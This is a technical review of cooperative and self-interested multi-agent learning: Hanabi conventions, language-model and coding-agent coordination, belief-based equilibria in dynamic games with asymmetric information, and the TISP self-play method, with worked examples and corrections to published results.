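Other-Play prevents agents from giving different meanings to things the rules treat alike, such as the five colours. The designer has to specify these symmetries, and conventions that do not depend on them can still differ between runs.

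Off-belief learning changes how the agent updates its beliefs. During training, the agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed base policy, whatever policy produced them. At level 1 the base policy is random, so the agent infers only the literal content of a hint. At level 2 it interprets actions as if a level-1 player had taken them, and so on. Separate training runs tend to arrive at compatible conventions because they start from the same random policy and each level builds on the one below.

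Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much these agents rely on conventions. For every card played, they calculated the chance of a wrong play from the literal hints and the visible cards, then compared it with how often such plays failed. The difference is the "convention gap", a measure from *The Convention Gap* (2026). That paper checked the calculation on 100,545 plays, and none of the 70,182 rated certain to succeed failed. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level 1, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people. A larger gap does not mean better play, since level 5 scored 24.16 and the average human pair scored 18.52.

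Most of the difference between people and level 5 agents came from hints that touch one card to convey information about another. These hints accounted for about 4% of human plays, but agents at every level failed to learn to use them well. A partner trained this way can understand much of what people mean but still miss some of their most indirect hints.

Other researchers change what agents optimise. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) compares ordinary self-play agents with agents trained to be cautious about what their partners might do, using a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. Both kinds scored lower with partners from separate training runs, but the cautious agents' scores fell much less.

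Language models start with knowledge of how people play Hanabi, and they have no training partner with whom they could develop private conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points. When two different models played together, their score fell between the scores each got with copies of itself. By contrast, mixed pairs of agents trained by ordinary self-play often do far worse than either agent does with copies of itself.

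Newer models do better by writing a program to play the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents for programs that would work with partners written independently. The coding agents could test a program only with a copy of itself. In one kitchen of a cooking game, the players have to form a convention as they go. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with their training partners and −30 with agents from other runs, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with copies of themselves and 218 with programs from other runs. The programs also worked with programs by other companies' models, which matters because separate runs of one model may share habits that a stranger lacks.

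A written description of a partner's conventions can replace training with that partner. Chirra and colleagues paired the Hanabi programs with a bot that follows the human players' published conventions. When the models had read those conventions first, their programs scored higher with the bot than earlier methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Dizdarević and colleagues had found that a description also helped an older language model, DeepSeek-R1, which chose each move itself. Its average score with the human-like partners was 5.43 points without the description and 9.91 with it in the instructions.

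The programs scored lower in self-play than the strongest trained agents. Chirra and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches, training an agent by self-play while encouraging it to choose the actions that a program would choose. The combined agent came close to the best self-play scores and scored highest with both the bot and the human-like partners.

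## Self-interested players with a shared public belief: the broadcast game

Hanabi partners want each other to read their actions correctly, but players with separate payoffs may gain when others misread them. A coordinator therefore cannot simply choose a strategy for everyone, because each player will follow a strategy only if it is a best response to what the others do and believe.

What others infer from a player's action depends on the strategy they think the player is using. Their inference affects how they respond, and so which strategy is best for the player. The belief update and the strategy therefore have to be solved together. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) and *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) independently give ways to do this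 one period at a time.

### Two agents and one channel

Ouyang and colleagues illustrate their method with a broadcast game, in which two agents share a communication channel for two periods. Each agent has a buffer that holds one packet, and only that agent knows whether it is full. In each period, an agent with a packet can send it or wait, and both agents see who sent. If exactly one agent sends, the packet gets through and both agents earn 1. If both send, the packets collide and stay in their buffers. A new packet then arrives at each agent with probability 0.5, and an agent whose buffer is still full has to drop the new packet and loses 2.

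An agent's type is the state of its buffer, so types change during play. The public belief consists of two numbers, $b_1$ and $b_2$, the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 have a packet.

Suppose an agent has a packet in the second period, which is the last, and the other agent sends with probability $q$. Sending earns 1 if the other agent is silent and loses 1 on average after a collision, so its expected payoff is $1 - 2q$. Waiting earns 1 if the other agent sends but always incurs an average dropping penalty of 1, so its expected payoff is $q - 1$. Sending is therefore better when $q$ is below 2/3. Ouyang and colleagues use the following equilibrium for this period.

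| Public belief | What agents with a packet do | Agent 1's payoff with a packet | Agent 1's payoff without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 2/3 | Both send | $1 - 2b_2$ | $b_2$ |
| Only $b_1$ at least 2/3 | Agent 1 sends, agent 2 waits | 1 | 0 |
| Only $b_2$ at least 2/3 | Agent 2 sends, agent 1 waits | $b_2 - 1$ | $b_2$ |
| Both at least 2/3 | Agent $i$ sends with probability $2/(3b_i)$ | −1/3 | 2/3 |

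An agent that probably has a packet gets priority over one that probably doesn't. If $b_2$ is 0.5, agent 1 with a packet expects a payoff of 0 when $b_1$ is just below 2/3 and 1 when $b_1$ reaches 2/3. Agent 1 can therefore gain in the second period from what agent 2 infers in the first.

### Two ways to read silence

After the first period, some inferences don't depend on strategy. A collision proves that both buffers are full. A successful transmission empties the sender's buffer, so the belief about the sender becomes 0.5, the chance of a new packet. But an agent may be silent because it has no packet or because it chose to wait. If agent $i$ is expected to send a packet with probability $\beta_i$, its silence changes the belief to

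$$b_i' = \frac{0.5 + b_i(0.5 - \beta_i)}{1 - b_i \beta_i}.$$

In this example, both beliefs start at 0.5. If agent 1 is expected to send whenever it can, its silence means that its buffer was empty, and the new belief is 0.5. If it is expected always to wait, its silence gives no information about the old packet, and the possible arrival of a new one raises the belief to 0.75.

Ouyang and colleagues solve the first period numerically, but this case is small enough to check by hand. Either expectation about agent 1 can be correct in equilibrium.

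In one equilibrium, both agents send whenever they have a packet. Suppose agent 1 has one. If it sends, it succeeds half the time, earning 1 in the first period and 0.25 on average in the second. Otherwise it collides, losing 1 in the first period and 1/3 in the second. Its average total from sending is −0.042. If it waits, it loses 0.5 on average in the first period and expects 0 in the second, because agent 2 takes its silence as a sign of an empty buffer. Its average total from waiting is −0.5, so agent 1 does better by sending.

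In another equilibrium, agent 1 always waits in the first period and agent 2 sends whenever it can. Silence now leaves $b_1$ at 0.75, which gives agent 1 the right of way in the second period. Waiting is worth −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, while sending is still worth −0.042, so agent 1 waits. Agent 2 has no reason to change either, because it can send without risking a collision.

Agent 2 behaves the same way in the first period of both equilibria, but agent 1's best action differs because agent 2 interprets silence differently. The second equilibrium is better for both agents, giving each an average payoff of 0.75 before they look in their buffers, compared with 0.354 in the first.

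### The stage condition

Both methods look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the public belief and the player's own current type. Ouyang and colleagues call it a common-information-based perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and Vasal and colleagues call it a structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Let $g_i(a_i \mid \theta_i)$ be player $i$'s prescription, which may now be random, and let $T_i$ give the probabilities of the player's next type. In the version used by Vasal and colleagues, the belief about player $i$ changes to

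$$F_i(b_i, g_i, a)(\theta_i') = \frac{\sum_{\theta_i} b_i(\theta_i)\, g_i(a_i \mid \theta_i)\, T_i(\theta_i' \mid \theta_i, a)}{\sum_{\theta_i} b_i(\theta_i)\, g_i(a_i \mid \theta_i)}.$$

A profile of prescriptions $g^*$ solves the stage game at public belief $b$ if, for every player $i$ and every type $\theta_i$,

$$g_i^*(\cdot \mid \theta_i) \in \arg\max_{g_i(\cdot \mid \theta_i)} \mathbb{E}\Big[ R_i(\theta, a) + V_i^{t+1}\big(F(b, g^*, a),\, \theta_i'\big) \Big].$$

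Here $R_i$ is player $i$'s payoff in this period, $V_i^{t+1}$ is its value from the next period on, and $F$ collects the updates for all players. The average is over the other players' types, drawn from $b$, and over everyone's actions. Player $i$ acts according to $g_i$ and the others according to $g_{-i}^*$.

The player varies $g_i$, but the belief update still uses $g_i^*$, because a player who secretly changes strategy changes its own actions but not how others interpret them. The solution must equal the $g_i^*$ used in the update, so $g^*$ appears on both sides of the condition.

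An ordinary Bellman step would put $g_i$ inside $F$ as well, which gives the wrong answer in the broadcast game. Suppose both agents are expected to send, and agent 1 considers waiting. The Bellman step would raise $b_1$ to 0.75 after silence and value waiting at 0.5. But agent 2 doesn't know about the new plan, so the belief stays at 0.5 and waiting is worth −0.5.

The Bellman step would be correct if agent 1 could publicly commit to its strategy. It is also correct for a team, whose members all know when the coordinator changes a prescription. A learning algorithm that differentiates through the belief update with respect to a player's own strategy also treats changes in that strategy as public.

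Once the belief update is fixed, each player faces an ordinary MDP whose state is its own type and the public belief. Both papers prove that if the other players use only their own types and the public belief, a player cannot do better by using more of the history. The solution is therefore an equilibrium against any deviation, including one that uses the full history, and does not require assuming that players have limited memory.

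### Solving backwards and playing forwards

The full method has a backward and a forward pass.

1. Set every player's value after the last period to zero.
2. For every possible public belief in the last period, find prescriptions that satisfy the stage condition, and record the value to each type.
3. Use these values to solve the stage games of the previous period, and continue back to the start.
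4. During play, begin with the prior, look up the prescriptions for the current belief, observe the actions and update the belief.

The backward pass has to cover all beliefs because it is computed before the beliefs that play will reach are known. Vasal and colleagues also prove a converse, that every structured equilibrium can be produced by some choice of solutions in the backward pass.

Computation grows linearly with the number of periods, while a search over complete strategies and beliefs grows double-exponentially (Vasal, 2018, *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states*). But there are infinitely many beliefs, so a program has to use a grid or another approximation. Each stage game is also hard to solve. According to Ouyang and colleagues, solving one is as complex as finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-period game.

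When each player has two actions, Vasal and colleagues split the search into cases according to whether each type never, sometimes or always takes a given action. Two players with two types each give $3^4 = 81$ cases. Three players with four types each would give $3^{12} = 531,441$.

The basic method relies on these assumptions:

- The players' types start out independent. Each player's next type depends on its current type and everyone's actions, with independent chance events for different players.
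- Each player sees its own type, and everyone sees all actions.
- Payoffs do not reveal extra information about types during play.
- Everyone knows the prior, the transition probabilities and the payoff functions.

When players' types are independent, the public belief is simply the product of separate beliefs about each player. A player learns nothing about the others' types from its own, so all players can use the same belief about any given opponent. Vasal (2018) extends the method to types that are correlated but never change. Each player conditions the public belief on its own type before planning. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023) drops the requirement that everyone see all actions and computes equilibria sequentially where suitable ones exist.

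A designer also has to choose off-path beliefs, which are the beliefs players hold after an action that the equilibrium strategies rule out. Vasal and colleagues ignore what such an action might reveal about the current type and apply only the usual transitions to the next type. They note that a different rule would produce a different set of equilibria. Ouyang and colleagues allow any belief consistent with the physical rules of the game. In the broadcast game, for example, an agent that sends must have had a packet, even if nobody expected it to send.

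### Paying to reveal a type

Vasal and colleagues apply their method to a public goods game. In each of two periods, two players decide at the same time whether to contribute. Both earn 1 if at least one contributes, and each contributor pays a private cost. Each player's cost is 0.2 with probability 0.9 and 1.2 otherwise, and stays the same in both periods.

In one equilibrium, player 1 never contributes in the first period, while player 2 contributes exactly when its cost is low, so player 2's action reveals its cost. A low-cost player 2 could pretend to have a high cost by not contributing. Player 1 would then contribute in the second period if its own cost were low, which would raise player 2's expected payoff in that period from 0.8 to 0.9. But player 2 would give up 0.8 in the first period, so pretending isn't worthwhile.

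The incentives change when the game continues indefinitely and players care more about the future. Under some public beliefs, low-cost players stop contributing so that others will think their cost is high and contribute instead. High-cost players sometimes contribute at an immediate loss because doing so helps the players coordinate. With a discount factor of 0.95, simulated players learned each other's types almost completely within a few rounds for nearly every initial belief.

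The equilibrium was also efficient. A low-cost player's value, converted to a payoff per round, was between 0.865 and 0.894, depending on the initial beliefs. Two low-cost players would each get 0.9 if they coordinated perfectly and at most 0.81 if they randomised independently. For high-cost players, the range was 0.3 to 0.395, compared with 0.4 under perfect coordination and 0.16 under independent randomising.

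### When no belief-based equilibrium exists

Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it may not have one in which strategies depend on history only through the public belief. The standard existence proof requires payoffs to change continuously with strategies. Payoffs in the broadcast game don't, because a small change in belief near 2/3 can switch the right of way.

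Ouyang and colleagues prove that structured equilibria exist for a subclass of games in which players' actions do not affect how the hidden information evolves, and each player's private information affects only the other players' payoffs. This includes cheap-talk games, in which players send messages that do not directly affect payoffs. Their proof constructs an equilibrium in which nobody's actions depend on private information, so it does not establish whether equilibria with signalling exist. Vasal and colleagues give a sufficient condition for existence with more general stage games, but their own public good game has a structured equilibrium even though its first period violates the condition.

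A belief-based equilibrium does not always exist in the general model of Ouyang and colleagues, contrary to their conjecture. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) shows that such equilibria can fail to exist, and *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gives a small zero-sum counterexample.

In their game, Alice sees a number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. She multiplies it by +1 or −1 and earns a small bonus $c$, below 1/3, if she chooses +1. Bob sees her choice but neither the original number nor the product. He then chooses U or D. Alice earns 2 if the product is +1 and Bob chooses U, 1 if the product is −1 and Bob chooses D, and nothing otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

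In the only equilibrium, Alice makes the product +1 with probability 1/3, whichever number she saw. Bob's belief that the product is +1 is therefore 1/3 after either choice, which makes him indifferent between U and D. But he must respond differently to the two choices to cancel Alice's bonus. He plays U with probability $1/3 - c$ if she chose +1 and $1/3 + c$ if she chose −1. With a bonus of 0.1, these probabilities are 0.23 and 0.43. A strategy that depends only on his belief cannot do this, because his belief is the same after both choices.

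*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) presents a proof that a structured equilibrium always exists, but the counterexample satisfies the paper's assumptions and contradicts this result. The proof treats the set of belief-based strategies as closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it. Alice and Bob's game shows that the set is not always closed. If Alice's probabilities are slightly different from 1/3, Bob's two beliefs can differ slightly, and he can respond to them differently. As her probabilities approach 1/3, the difference between the beliefs shrinks to zero, but his responses can stay different. In the limit he then responds in two ways to the same belief, so his strategy is no longer belief-based.

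### Equilibria that depend on more history

Even when a belief-based equilibrium exists, the game may have other equilibria that the method cannot find. In an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects. But no player has a hidden type, so the public belief never changes, even after a defection. Players who act only on this belief must therefore act the same way after cooperation and defection, so they cannot punish defectors.

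Vasal and colleagues prove that belief-based strategies can produce every combination of expected payoffs that general strategies can. However, converting an equilibrium to belief-based strategies may not produce another equilibrium. Converting one player's strategy requires knowing everyone's strategies, so the conversion can give a player a good reason to deviate that they didn't have before.

Tang and colleagues show that keeping the full public history solves both problems in a close variant of these models. Each player can forget its past types and use only its current type and the public history. Equilibria in such strategies always exist, and they preserve all the payoffs available in Bayes-Nash equilibria and in sequential equilibria, a stricter relative of perfect Bayesian equilibria. They may lose some payoffs available under weak versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and the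 public history keeps growing. Tang and colleagues leave open whether some other summary that depends on the players' strategies could guarantee existence or preserve all equilibria.

Tang and colleagues show that a belief-based equilibrium always exists when the public belief does not depend on players' strategies. This happens, for instance, if players' actions reveal nothing about the hidden state beyond what everyone will learn anyway. The method can still miss equilibria in which players use more of the history than the belief captures.

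### What a learning algorithm has to get right

A model-free learner estimates values from sampled play without knowing the transition probabilities. To satisfy the stage condition, it also needs a belief update that stays fixed while it improves its policy and that matches the policy it ends up learning. A simple approach alternates between learning best responses to the current policies and belief update, and recomputing the update from the new policies. This process may never converge, but if the policies and update stop changing and the best responses are exact at every belief, the result satisfies the stage condition.

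In the broadcast game, the agents can switch back and forth between sending and waiting forever. Suppose both first-period beliefs are 0.8 and the second-period strategies are those in the table. If both agents are expected always to send, collisions are so likely that an agent with a packet gets −0.82 from sending and −0.2 from waiting, so both switch to waiting. Once the belief update assumes that both wait, sending is worth 1.4 and waiting −1.33, so both switch back. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent sends with probability 0.66, which makes both indifferent between sending and waiting.

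In an ordinary discounted MDP, each Bellman step shrinks the error in the estimated values by at least a fixed factor. Convergence proofs for methods such as Q-learning depend on this property. Vasal and colleagues point out that the argument does not apply to their infinite-horizon equation, because its policy solves a fixed-point condition rather than a maximisation. Their theorem guarantees an equilibrium if the equation has a bounded solution, but not that repeated updates will find such a solution.

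In Alice and Bob's game, a policy whose only input is the public belief cannot represent the exact equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium is possible if Alice's probabilities differ slightly from 1/3 and Bob responds very differently to two almost identical beliefs. Such a response would be hard for a neural network to learn if it gives similar outputs for similar beliefs. Adding Alice's action to the inputs of Bob's network removes this difficulty.

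## Self-play over beliefs in security and signalling games: TISP

A single neural network often fails to learn a policy that changes sharply when the belief changes slightly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* by training a separate policy for each of many sampled beliefs. Their method, Temporal-Induced Self-Play (TISP), solves a game from the last round backwards, as Ouyang and Vasal do, but uses reinforcement learning in each round. Both players learn by playing against each other (self-play).

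The basic version has two players and a fixed number of rounds $L$. Player 1 has a type $\theta$, drawn once from a known prior, and player 2 has no private information. Both players see the states and actions, but they learn their payoffs only at the end, so that payoffs cannot reveal the type during play. The public belief $b$ is therefore player 2's belief about player 1's type. In each round, player 1 follows a policy $\pi_1(a_1 \mid s, b, \theta)$ and player 2 follows a policy $\pi_2(a_2 \mid s, b)$. After player 1 acts, Bayes' rule updates $b$ to the next belief $b'$, using the probability under $\pi_1$ that each type would take that action.

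### Training from the last round backwards

In ordinary self-play, every game starts at the beginning, so the players practise only in situations that their current policies reach. Their replies to unusual moves can stay poor, and perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires good replies to those moves too. TISP gives the players practice everywhere:

1. Choose $K$ beliefs $b_1, \dots, b_K$ spread over the whole range of possible beliefs.
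2. Begin with the last round. For each sampled belief, start many one-round games, each in a random state and with a type drawn at random from that belief.
3. Let both players learn from these games, and estimate what each state is worth to them at that belief.
4. Move back one round and do the same, but add to each payoff the estimated value of the next round at the new state and the new belief.
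5. Continue until the first round.

This replaces one long game with many short ones. The policies for different beliefs in the same round do not depend on each other, so they can be trained in parallel. The simulator must be able to start a game in any round and state, but the algorithm does not need the transition probabilities.

The new belief $b$ in step 4 rarely matches a sampled one, so TISP takes a weighted average of the policies and values at all the sampled beliefs. The weight of $b_k$ is $1/\max(\kappa, \|b - b_k\|^2)$, where $\kappa$ is a small constant, so the beliefs nearest to $b$ count most.

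During play, TISP starts from the prior, updates the belief after each of player 1's actions and looks up the averaged policy. It always uses player 1's trained policy in the update, even if the real opponent plays differently. If the opponent takes an action that has probability zero under the trained policy, TISP resets the belief to uniform.

For player 1 and player 2 alike, the learning in step 3 can follow either of two rules. TISP-CFR uses regret matching. For each action, it adds up how much more the player would have earned by taking that action every time, and it then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. TISP-PG uses the policy gradient, which changes the parameters $\omega$ of a policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff. For player 1, Chen and colleagues derive

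$$\nabla_\omega V^\theta(s,b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ Q^\theta(s,b,a)\, \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(a_1 \mid s,b,\theta) + \gamma\, \nabla_\omega b' \cdot \nabla_{b'} V^\theta(s',b') \Big],$$

where $Q^\theta$ is the expected total payoff after the actions $a$.

The first term is the standard policy gradient, which makes actions with higher values more likely. The second term appears because the next belief depends on player 1's policy through Bayes' rule. It multiplies the effect of a policy change on the next belief by the effect of that belief on later payoffs. For example, if an attacker earns more when the defender is unsure of its type, this term pushes the attacker's types to behave more alike. The stage condition of Ouyang and Vasal lacks this term because it keeps the belief update fixed while a player improves its strategy.

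### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues call a strategy profile an $\epsilon$-PBE if no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing strategy after any history. According to their Theorem 4.2, TISP produces one with

$$\epsilon = L\left(dU + \frac{c}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled one, $T$ is the number of learning iterations, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the learning rule. $U$ is $L$ times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in a single round. The term $dU$ is the loss from using a policy at a belief it was not trained on, and $c/\sqrt{T}$ is the error that remains after $T$ iterations. Both accumulate over the rounds because training in each round uses the values of later rounds.

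Suppose a game has 10 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1 in each. Then $U = 10$, and sampling contributes $100d$ to the error. To keep this contribution below 1, a tenth of the highest possible total payoff, every belief must lie within 0.01 of a sampled belief. With two types and distance measured as the sum of absolute differences, this takes 100 evenly spaced beliefs in each round. With three types, the beliefs fill a triangle instead of a line, so the number needed grows roughly as the square of the number for two types.

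The theorem applies to zero-sum games with finitely many states, a finite horizon and private information on one side. In other games, the same argument gives only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint play that no player can improve on by committing in advance to a fixed strategy instead. Averaging policies also relies on the game being zero-sum. If two drivers both learn to keep left at one sampled belief and both learn to keep right at the next, drivers who independently follow the average of these policies will collide half the time.

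Within each iteration, the proof treats the payoffs from later rounds as fixed, so it covers gradient ascent without the extra gradient term.

One step of the proof also looks incomplete. The bound applies to the average of complete strategies over all iterations, each of which combines that iteration's policy for the current round with later replies computed for its own beliefs. During play, however, TISP computes one belief from the trained policy and looks up one reply. This difference matters in Alice and Bob's game, which is zero-sum and gives only Alice private information. In equilibrium, Bob's belief leaves him indifferent between U and D, so any mixture of the two is optimal when the last round is trained alone. Yet he needs a particular mixture after each of Alice's choices to cancel her bonus. If he chose U half the time after both, Alice could raise her average payoff by 1/3.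 Interpolation might produce the right mixtures, but the proof does not show that it will. For games with continuous actions, *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) instead solves for the two players' strategies separately, using a primal and a dual formulation of the game.

### Security games

Chen and colleagues first tested TISP on a repeated security game. In each round, an attacker picks a position to attack and a defender picks one to guard. The attacker receives a reward if the position is unguarded and a penalty otherwise, and both amounts depend on the attacker's type. An attacker that always attacks its favourite target soon reveals its type.

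The table shows the average error $\epsilon$ over five games with 10 rounds, two positions and a uniform prior. In the general-sum version, the players' payoffs need not add up to zero.

| Method | Zero-sum, 2 types | General-sum, 2 types | Zero-sum, 3 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| TISP-PG | 0.881 | 0.892 | 1.888 |
| Recurrent policy that reads the history | 15.18 | 34.62 | 18.20 |
| Belief policy with backward training only | 27.51 | 83.00 | 40.75 |
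| Belief policy with ordinary training | 101.2 | 89.21 | 79.74 |

A policy given the belief as an input, with no other change, did worse than a recurrent network given the history. In the zero-sum game with two types, backward training cut the belief policy's error to about a quarter, and sampling separate beliefs then cut it by a further factor of 31. In the general-sum game, backward training alone barely helped.

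TISP-PG's error was almost the same in the general-sum games, which the theorem does not cover. This is good evidence for these particular games, because $\epsilon$ measures how much each player could gain by deviating.

The researchers also compared TISP with mathematical programming, which writes the equilibrium conditions as one large optimisation problem. For this comparison they gave TISP the transition probabilities and averaged the results over 21 priors. With two positions and six rounds, mathematical programming reached an error of about 0.00001, against 0.211 for TISP-PG and 0.190 for TISP-CFR. But the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of rounds, and it ran out of memory at seven. TISP-PG and TISP-CFR could handle 10 rounds, with errors of 0.473 and 0.499. With five positions these rose to 0.842 and 0.847. In the games that mathematical programming could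 not solve, Chen and colleagues put TISP's error at about 0.1% of the total payoff.

### Hiding a type in the Tagging game

The Tagging game takes place on an 8 × 8 grid and lasts five steps. Player 1 is an ally or an enemy with equal probability. An ally's goal is to reach the upper left corner, and an enemy's is to reach the upper right. Player 2's goal is to stay close to player 1, and it may tag player 1 when nearby, unless player 1 has entered a river that crosses the upper half of the grid. Player 2 gains 10 points for tagging an enemy and loses 20 for tagging an ally. Player 1 loses 10 points whenever player 2 tags it, whatever its type.

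Player 2 gains by tagging only if its belief $b$ that player 1 is an enemy is above 2/3, since $10b - 20(1-b)$ is positive only then. An enemy can therefore protect itself by moving like an ally often enough to keep $b$ below 2/3.

TISP-PG learned to do this. From one starting position, allies moved up with probability 0.839 and left with probability 0.159, while enemies did so with probabilities 0.932 and 0.066. A move up therefore raises the belief that the player is an enemy only to 0.53, and a move left lowers it to 0.29. Chen and colleagues write that the policy keeps this belief below 1/3, which these probabilities contradict, but it does stay below the tagging threshold of 2/3. (Their appendix lists the tagging rewards as 20 and −10, which would put the threshold at 1/3, but the learned play fits the rewards in the main text.) With TISP-CFR and with the belief policy that had ordinary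 training, allies always moved left and enemies always moved up, so the first move revealed the type.

The grid world is too large to calculate the error exactly, so Chen and colleagues instead took 256 situations from after the second round and trained a new player 2 against each method's player 1.

| Method | New player 2 | Player 1 as ally | Player 1 as enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TISP-PG | −1.90 | −2.55 | −2.41 |
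| TISP-CFR | −1.82 | −3.17 | −4.49 |
| Recurrent policy | −1.67 | −2.87 | −2.71 |
| Belief policy with ordinary training | −0.98 | −3.26 | −9.29 |

TISP-PG's player 1 did best as either type, but its lead over the recurrent policy was small, and it trained on 10 million samples, compared with about 2 million for the recurrent policy and the ordinary belief policy. The test measures how well player 1 does when player 2 adapts to its strategy, but not whether player 1 could gain by secretly changing that strategy, which an equilibrium also has to rule out. The Exposing game shows how much these two conditions can differ.

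### A learned policy that is not an equilibrium

The Exposing game has two rounds, and player 1 has one of two types. In the first round, player 1 earns 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 2. In the second, player 2 can guess player 1's type, earning 10 if right and losing 20 if wrong, or decline to guess and earn 0. Player 1 earns 5 if player 2 guesses, right or wrong. Player 1 therefore wants player 2 to be confident enough to guess, but player 1's payoffs don't depend on its type.

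Chen and colleagues report that only TISP-PG learned to separate the types. Type 1 took action 1 with probability 0.985 and earned 5.985, while type 2 took it with probability 0.258 and earned 5.258. Under TISP-CFR, both types always took action 1 and earned 1 each. Under TISP-PG without the extra gradient term, both took it with probability 0.969 and earned 0.969 each. In the profile the researchers list as the optimal perfect Bayesian equilibrium, type 1 always takes action 1 and type 2 takes it a third of the time, for payoffs of 6 and 5.333.

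The published payoffs contradict this account. The following check, which is not in the paper, uses those payoffs and assumes that the two types are equally likely. This assumption fits the paper's remark that the game has two symmetric optimal solutions.

If player 2 believes that player 1 is type 1 with probability $b$, guessing type 1 earns $10b - 20(1-b) = 30b - 20$ on average, which is positive only if $b$ exceeds 2/3. Chen and colleagues give this threshold as 1/3, but under that rule player 2 would have to guess both types at once at a belief of 0.5, and either guess would lose 5 on average.

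In the profile listed as optimal, action 1 raises the belief in type 1 to $1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75$, so player 2 guesses type 1. Only type 2 takes action 2, so player 2 guesses type 2 after seeing it. Player 1 therefore always gets the 5 points for a guess, and type 2 can get the extra point every time by always taking action 1. This raises its payoff from 5.333 to 6, so the profile is not an equilibrium. Player 2 would still guess type 1 after action 1, so its average payoff would fall from 5 to −5.

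The policy TISP-PG learned has the same fault, since type 2 could raise its payoff from 5.258 to 6. The table compares these profiles with two equilibria and with the best profile available to a player 1 that can commit to its strategy.

| Profile | Type 1 takes action 1 | Type 2 takes action 1 | Payoffs of types 1 and 2 | Type 2's payoff from secretly always taking action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
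| Learned by TISP-PG | 0.985 | 0.258 | 5.985, 5.258 | 6 |
| Listed as optimal | 1 | 1/3 | 6, 5.333 | 6 |
| Best commitment | 1 | 1/2 | 6, 5.5 | 6 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 1 | 1/2 | 5, 5 | 5 |
| Pooling equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In the mixed equilibrium, action 1 leaves the belief in type 1 at 2/3, so player 2 is willing to randomise. After action 1, player 2 guesses type 1 with probability 0.8, which makes the action worth $1 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5$. After action 2, it always guesses type 2, and that action is also worth 5, so neither type can gain by switching actions.

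Neither type can get more than 5 in equilibrium. Both types have the same payoffs, so they agree on which action is better. If they strictly prefer one action, both take it, so player 2 learns nothing about the type and does not guess, and they get at most 1. If they are indifferent, each gets the payoff from action 2, which is at most 5. Payoffs of 6 and 5.333 therefore cannot come from an equilibrium of this game.

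TISP-PG earned the highest rewards, but it also left player 1 the most to gain by secretly changing strategy. Averaged over the two types, this gain is about 0.38 for TISP-PG, 0.03 for the version without the extra term and 0 for TISP-CFR.

### How the extra term creates commitment

Suppose type 1 always takes action 1, and let $x$ be the probability that type 2 takes action 1. If $x$ starts below 1/2, player 2 guesses after both actions. Type 2's payoff then depends on whether player 2 finds out about changes in $x$.

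- If type 2 changes $x$ in secret, player 2 keeps guessing, and type 2 earns $5 + x$. Its best choice is $x = 1$.
- If player 2 sees each change and updates its beliefs, type 2 still earns $5 + x$ as long as $x$ is below 1/2. Above 1/2, action 1 no longer convinces player 2, and type 2 earns only $5 - 4x$. Its best choice is just below 1/2.

The extra gradient term accounts for the effect of a new policy on player 2's next belief, as if player 2 saw the change. TISP-PG therefore looks for the best strategy that player 1 could publicly commit to. In Exposing, no equilibrium both includes such a strategy and gives the payoffs expected from committing to it.

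The term would have almost no effect here if TISP computed later values exactly. Player 1's second-round payoff is 5 when player 2 is confident and 0 otherwise, so its slope with respect to the belief is zero except at the two thresholds. Averaging over sampled beliefs smooths these jumps. For example, with samples at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the averaged value at a belief of 0.6 is about 1.9, although the true value is 0. This artificial slope allows the gradient to separate the types when they start out uninformative. It probably also explains why type 2 stopped at 0.258, well short of 1/2, since the smoothed value begins to fall before the belief reaches the threshold.

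Commitment is the right goal when a player can announce its strategy. Brero, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, study a designer who publishes the rules of a market before participants with private types respond. They include this response in the designer's learning environment. Each episode begins with many unrewarded plays of the game, in which the participants learn to respond to the designer's policy, and ends with one rewarded play. They prove that the best policy in this environment, among those that could be used in the original game, is the optimal commitment for the given model of how participants learn. TISP-PG's extra term has a similar effect, but no announcement justifies it.

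In a two-player zero-sum game, commitment does not change either player's value, so the same idea is much less risky there. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) uses it explicitly in zero-sum games where one player has private information. An outer optimisation sets how the informed player's actions reveal its type, Bayes' rule gives the resulting beliefs, and an inner calculation solves the game that follows.

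### What player 2 believes after an unexpected action

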